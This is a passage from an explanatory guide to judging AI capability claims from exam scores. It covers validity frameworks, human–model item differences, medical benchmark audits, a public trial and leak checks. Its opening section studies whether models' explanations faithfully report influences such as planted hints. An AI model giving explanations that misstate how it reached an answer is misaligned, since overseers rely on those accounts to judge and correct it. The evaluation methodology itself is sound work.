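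The hints should point to right options as well as wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations were noticeably more faithful when it had followed a wrong hint than when it had followed a right one. Testing only with wrong hints would make such a model's explanations for its correct answers look more trustworthy than they are.

The test also covers only the influences that the evaluator plants. A model's explanation might mention an expert's note, which is easy to describe, but omit a tendency to choose the longest option, which the model might not be able to report.

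#### Cut the reasoning short

For models that reason before answering, the evaluator can stop the reasoning at several points and ask for an answer each time. If the answer after the first sentence matches the model's final answer, the remaining sentences probably didn't determine it.

Early answers need to be compared across items of similar difficulty, because a model can answer an easy question immediately and then give a good argument for its answer. An early answer is more suspicious on a problem that takes several steps of calculation, especially if the model can't solve a version with new numbers.

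How much faithfulness matters depends on the claim. The content of a model's explanation is direct evidence that it can explain the forces on a thrown ball to a student, however it arrived at B. But a correct explanation is only partial evidence that the model used those forces to choose B. The changed items matter more for this second claim because they don't depend on the model's account of itself.

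### Right answers with poor explanations

A poor explanation is weak evidence that the answer was a lucky guess. People can often tell that a sentence in their own language is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule. A model may likewise solve a type of problem reliably but describe its method badly, particularly if it is small or is prompted for a one-line reason.

The scoring may also be at fault. A model might reject option A by noting that the ball's acceleration points downward throughout the flight. That argument is sound, but a strict grader with a rubric about pushes from the hand could give it no marks. Experts should read a sample of the reasons the grader rejected, add any valid alternatives to the rubric, and rescore every model with the new version, because rescoring only one would give it an unfair advantage.

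The evaluator can test whether a correct answer was luck by giving the model five new versions of the item. If the correct option varies and the options contain no cues, a model that guesses blindly among four options would get all five right only once in 1,024 attempts. If a model gets all five right but keeps writing that the throw pushes the ball upward, luck is no longer a reasonable explanation. The evaluator should credit the model with solving this kind of problem and record the false explanation as a separate failure, which would matter a great deal if the model were teaching physics.

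## Judge a capability claim that rests on an exam score

Suppose a company announces that its model passed the medical licensing exam and therefore has a doctor's knowledge. Withholding the answer options or testing for leaked questions can show how the model got its marks. But having a doctor's knowledge means much more than passing an exam, so the claim needs other evidence too.

### Split the claim into steps

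Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, not of the test itself. One exam can therefore support a modest claim about a model but not a bolder one. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this approach, called argument-based validity, to machine-learning benchmarks. Its first step is to state the intended conclusion precisely.

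Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain the four steps in Kane's framework. This is how they apply to the medical claim:

| Step | What it assumes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Score to items (scoring) | Each mark reflects a right or wrong answer to a sound question | Checks of the answer key, the wording and the reading of replies |
| Items to subject (generalisation) | The model would do as well on other questions about medicine | New questions, other formats, repeated runs |
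| Subject to practice (extrapolation) | The model can use this knowledge on real cases | Realistic cases, trials with people |
| Practice to decision | Its performance justifies a particular use | Benefits and harms compared with the alternatives |

Cook and Hatala illustrate the last step with a blood test for prostate cancer. Their example shows that an accurate measurement can still be a poor basis for a decision. The test result is strongly associated with cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend the test for screening because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and to treatment that often doesn't help.

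Strong evidence for one step doesn't make up for weak evidence for another. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that the steps also have to connect. A developer might test a model on exam questions while a hospital tests a product built on that model, with doctors correcting its output. Both studies can be sound even if the exam score doesn't explain the hospital's result. Reynolds recommends checking whether two studies have the same system, population, conditions, outcome and period.

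### Why a human pass mark doesn't transfer

Human examinees typically need about 60% to pass the licensing exam. When a medical student reaches that mark, examiners can assume the student also has experience that the questions don't test, such as talking to patients and noticing who looks seriously ill. Medical schools teach these skills alongside the facts in the exam, but a model can learn the facts without acquiring the skills. More generally, Cook and Hatala note that validity evidence strictly applies only to the purpose, setting and group it came from.

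The same problem can arise within the exam. Imagine a person and a model that get the same total on 100 four-option items:

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 60 items about facts | 42 right (70%) | 56 right (93%) |
| 40 items that require reading an image | 24 right (60%) | 10 right (25%) |
| Total | 66 | 66 |

The person and the model both pass the exam. The person's total is decent evidence that they can read medical images, because people who know the facts have usually learned to read images too. The model got only as many image items right as it would have by guessing.

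Differential item functioning means that examinees from two groups have different chances of getting an item right despite having the same ability. Analysts usually measure the difference by comparing odds. On the fact items, the odds of a right answer are 42 to 18, or 2.3, for the person and 56 to 4, or 14, for the model, so the model's odds are six times as high. On the image items, the person's odds are 4.5 times as high as the model's. Under guidelines from the testing organisation ETS, a ratio of two or more is large.

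In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues took a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high-school students had completed and gave it to six chatbots, 20 times each. Students averaged about 71% and chatbots about 76%, but their scores differed much more on some items. On an item about conservation of mass, 48% of students' answers and 98% of chatbots' answers were correct. On one about gas volumes, students scored 78% and chatbots 37%.

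To control for ability, they predicted each answer from the examinee's score on the other items, then tested whether knowing that the examinee was a chatbot improved the prediction. Two chemistry experts read the items where it did. The chatbots did relatively well where the distractors reflected common student misconceptions, and relatively badly where the item involved a diagram, subtle wording or a long calculation.

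As a control, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. In these controls, the method flagged nothing on a university entrance exam, and its worst false alarms on the chemistry test came from three items that did a poor job of separating stronger students from weaker ones. But the 120 chatbot runs came from only six chatbots, so the results describe those six better than they describe chatbots in general. The study also used a simpler method, and the published tables give opposite directions for every item that both methods flagged. The raw chemistry scores agree with the first method, so the labels for the simpler one are probably reversed.

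In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop treating scores on human tests as measurements of human traits in models. Before comparing people with models, an evaluator would have to establish measurement invariance, which means that people and models with the same level of the trait are equally likely to give any particular pattern of answers. This is a good reason not to read a pass on a medical exam as "equivalent to a doctor", but the exam still has some use because the score shows how many questions the model answers correctly.

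### From the score to the items

An audit of the exam itself is the natural place to start. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, a study in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, examined the errors of OpenAI's o1 on MedQA. The model got 1,210 of the 1,273 questions right, or 95%. Liu and colleagues then looked up the other 63 on the exam-preparation sites they came from:

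- 14 had lost a figure that the examinee needed. One asks about a heart patient's pressure–volume loop, which the question describes as "shown".
- 12 were ambiguous, and the sites had since corrected them. In one, a baby has a heart murmur, and the revised question adds muscle spasms that point to a particular genetic disorder.
- The other 37 were real errors. The researchers sorted these into failures to combine information from the case, wrong treatment decisions, faulty diagnosis and mistakes about basic principles.

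Faulty questions produced 41% of the apparent errors. Removing the 26 faulty questions raises o1's score only from 95% to 97%, so they hardly affect the claim about the model's knowledge. But the errors they produced would badly distort an analysis of which distractors the model chose.

Because the audit covered only wrong answers, the 97% isn't reliable either. The model may have picked the keyed answer on other questions with missing figures, which would be more worrying than the wrong answers because it might have memorized the key. An auditor should therefore also check a sample of the right answers.

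Neither o1 nor o3-mini explicitly identified a problem with any of the faulty questions, and the newer GPT-5.2 identified problems in only a few. A doctor would probably ask for a missing scan, but an exam prompt that requires an answer discourages a model from doing so.

### From the items to the subject

A high score on old questions could come from leaks into the training data, so the next step is to test with new ones. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) had six leading models from late 2025 write difficult medical questions until each had contributed 50 that passed review by the same six models. A search found no close copies of the questions in the public sources it covered.

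The six models scored between 85.7% and 91.7% on the 300 new questions. On a sample of 90 of them, five doctors averaged 85.6% and the models together scored 94.4%. The combined score favours the models because it counts a question as right if at least three of them answered it correctly. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08).

This is good evidence that the models' medical scores don't depend mainly on having seen the questions. Model-written questions can give away their answers through style, as the exam on an invented organ suggested, but the doctors also did well here, so the questions seem to draw on real medicine. Questions written by doctors would still be a better test.

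Leaks can also affect claims about a model's level more than claims about its rank. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, checked ten benchmarks and flagged six that worked differently for models released before and after the benchmark's publication. Dropping those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged (correlation 0.998) but halved the typical estimate of how price changes with capability. A claim that a model passed an exam is about its level, so a stable ranking doesn't show that leaks left the claim unaffected.

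#### Right once or right every time

A doctor who knows how to calculate a dose should get it right again tomorrow with a different patient's name on the chart. A one-off exam score doesn't measure this consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests it with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

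The researchers ran every question six times on 18 models. For each question, they calculated the chance that four runs drawn from the six would all be right, then multiplied the four results in a family. Suppose a model gets three questions right every time and the fourth in five runs out of six. There are 15 ways to draw four runs from six, and five of them avoid the wrong answer, so the family's score is

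1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15 = 33%,

even though 23 of the 24 answers, or 96%, were right.

The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4% on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

The 86% is higher than independent errors would produce. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were random, it would give 16 right answers in a row 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time. Errors must therefore cluster on certain questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six runs, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

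Kelly and colleagues also found that people did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on questions about images, while models showed the reverse order. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. This is another reason to distrust a human pass mark. However, the researchers selected questions that at least one model got wrong, so the set overrepresents models' weaknesses.

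The results don't show that people are more consistent than the best models, because people answered each original question only once and never saw the variants. They were right 90.8% of the time on the final set, even after the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of four people solved.

The benchmark isn't about medicine, but its results suggest what to test in medicine. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, which MedQA can't measure because it has no images. An evaluator could also apply the stricter measure to medical questions by changing details that shouldn't affect the difficulty, such as the patient's name or the order of the symptoms.

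### From the subject to practice

Exam questions describe the patient completely, but real patients may leave out the symptom that matters, and they have to understand the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in a written scenario, listed the conditions they thought relevant, and decided what care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches and trusted health sites.

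The models did well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the whole scenario. Much of that success disappeared once people were involved:

| Stage | A relevant condition appeared in |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 95% of answers |
| Model talking to a participant | 66–73% of conversations |
| Participant's final answer | fewer than 35% of answers |

The first drop suggests that the models didn't get all the information they needed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message left out important details. The second drop came after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, mostly wrong ones, and participants were poor at choosing among them.

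The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a model. People with a model were also no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care. Models alone chose the right level only 56% of the time, so the models were part of the problem.

#### What the exam scores predicted

Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Across scenarios, exam scores and people's results were largely uncorrelated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some scenarios had very few matching questions. Tinnitus had six, so one answer changed the score by 17 points. The large gap between exam scores and people's results doesn't have this problem.

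When a language model played the patient in place of the human participants, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, which was better than the real participants did. The simulated results also barely predicted how real people would do, so a developer can't rely on simulated patients in place of a trial with people.

The experiment took place in 2024, and all three models are now old. A newer model may ask better questions and explain its advice more clearly, so these results don't show what a current model would achieve. The participants also weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms better or worse. Still, the results show that a good exam score isn't enough to assume that patients will benefit.

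Exams also always include the right answer among the options, which a doctor can't count on. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a NOTA test on difficult cases published by a medical journal and also tried other wordings for the option. GPT-5.2 rejected the remaining diagnoses about half the time when it could choose "None of the above", but only 25% of the time when the option was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance", even though asking for help may be what the patient needs in practice.

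### Success without options

A model can exploit a flaw in a test and still have the ability the test was meant to measure, so it would also be a mistake to conclude from these problems that models know little and are just good at exams.

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems, and its Tier 4 contains the hardest ones with known solutions. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra. The problems have no answer options, so elimination and cues in the distractors can't explain these results.

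A high score still needs to be checked for leaks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI keeps the rest private. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had and 55% of the private ones. A leak would produce the opposite pattern. On the easier tiers, the model did somewhat better on the problems OpenAI had, but neither difference was statistically significant. A model that had memorised all 28 solutions and could solve nothing else would score 58% on Tier 4, far below 98%.

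Unsolved problems are an even better test, because there is no published solution to remember. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics by July 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and requires a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, with a budget of $300 per problem.

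A low score on such a test can also understate ability. Epoch AI cites an 18-page proof, generated by an OpenAI model, that took 1.2 million lines of Lean code to formalize. A model might find a correct argument but run out of money before finishing the formal version.

None of this shows that a model knows medicine. But the trial by Bean and colleagues provides some evidence, because it asked for relevant conditions without giving options, and the models, working alone, answered well. The scoring was generous, since naming one relevant condition was enough. In the earlier comparison on MedQA, GPT-5-mini also lost only about four points when the options were removed. If an exam turns out to be full of cues, a claim based on it lacks support but may still be true. To show that the knowledge is missing, an evaluator would need to find that the model fails sound questions regardless of format.

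### An evidence table for one model

Imagine a model that scores 94% on a text-only licensing exam with 1,200 questions. Its developer wants to claim that it has a doctor's knowledge and to offer it to the public as a medical adviser. The evaluator collects the results below, which are invented for this example.

These results support a narrower claim, that the model knows most of the medicine in text-based exam questions. They don't show that it has "a doctor's knowledge", because it does much worse than doctors on images. They also don't support using it to advise the public, because people did no better with it than without it. With 600 people in each group, the trial could have missed a benefit of about five points, but not a benefit of 15 points.

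| Step | Finding | What it means | Would a different result change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score to items | Of 72 wrong answers, 25 involve faulty questions, as do 3 of 100 sampled right answers | The score on sound questions is about 96% | **No.** Even twice as many faults would move the score by only a few points |
| Items to subject | 91% on 300 new questions written by doctors | Leaks explain little of the score | **Yes.** A score near 60% would undermine the claim about exam knowledge |
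| Items to subject | 87% on the same questions without options | The model rarely needs to recognise the answer | **Yes.** A large drop, with fair grading, would limit the claim to multiple choice |
| Items to subject | All 16 answers right in 78% of question families | The model sometimes fails on questions it can answer | **Only for the adviser.** A higher figure would remove one objection to unsupervised use |
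| Items to subject | 62% on new questions with images, compared with 85% for doctors | The claim has to exclude images | **Yes.** Matching the doctors would support a broader claim about knowledge |
| Subject to practice | Working alone on written cases, it names the right diagnosis in 90% and the right level of care in 70% | It can apply some of its knowledge to complete descriptions | **Not by itself.** Even a perfect score wouldn't show that patients benefit |
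| Practice to decision | 45% of people using the model choose the right level of care, compared with 44% without it | The trial found no clear benefit to the public | **Yes.** A clear improvement without serious harm would support a supervised launch |
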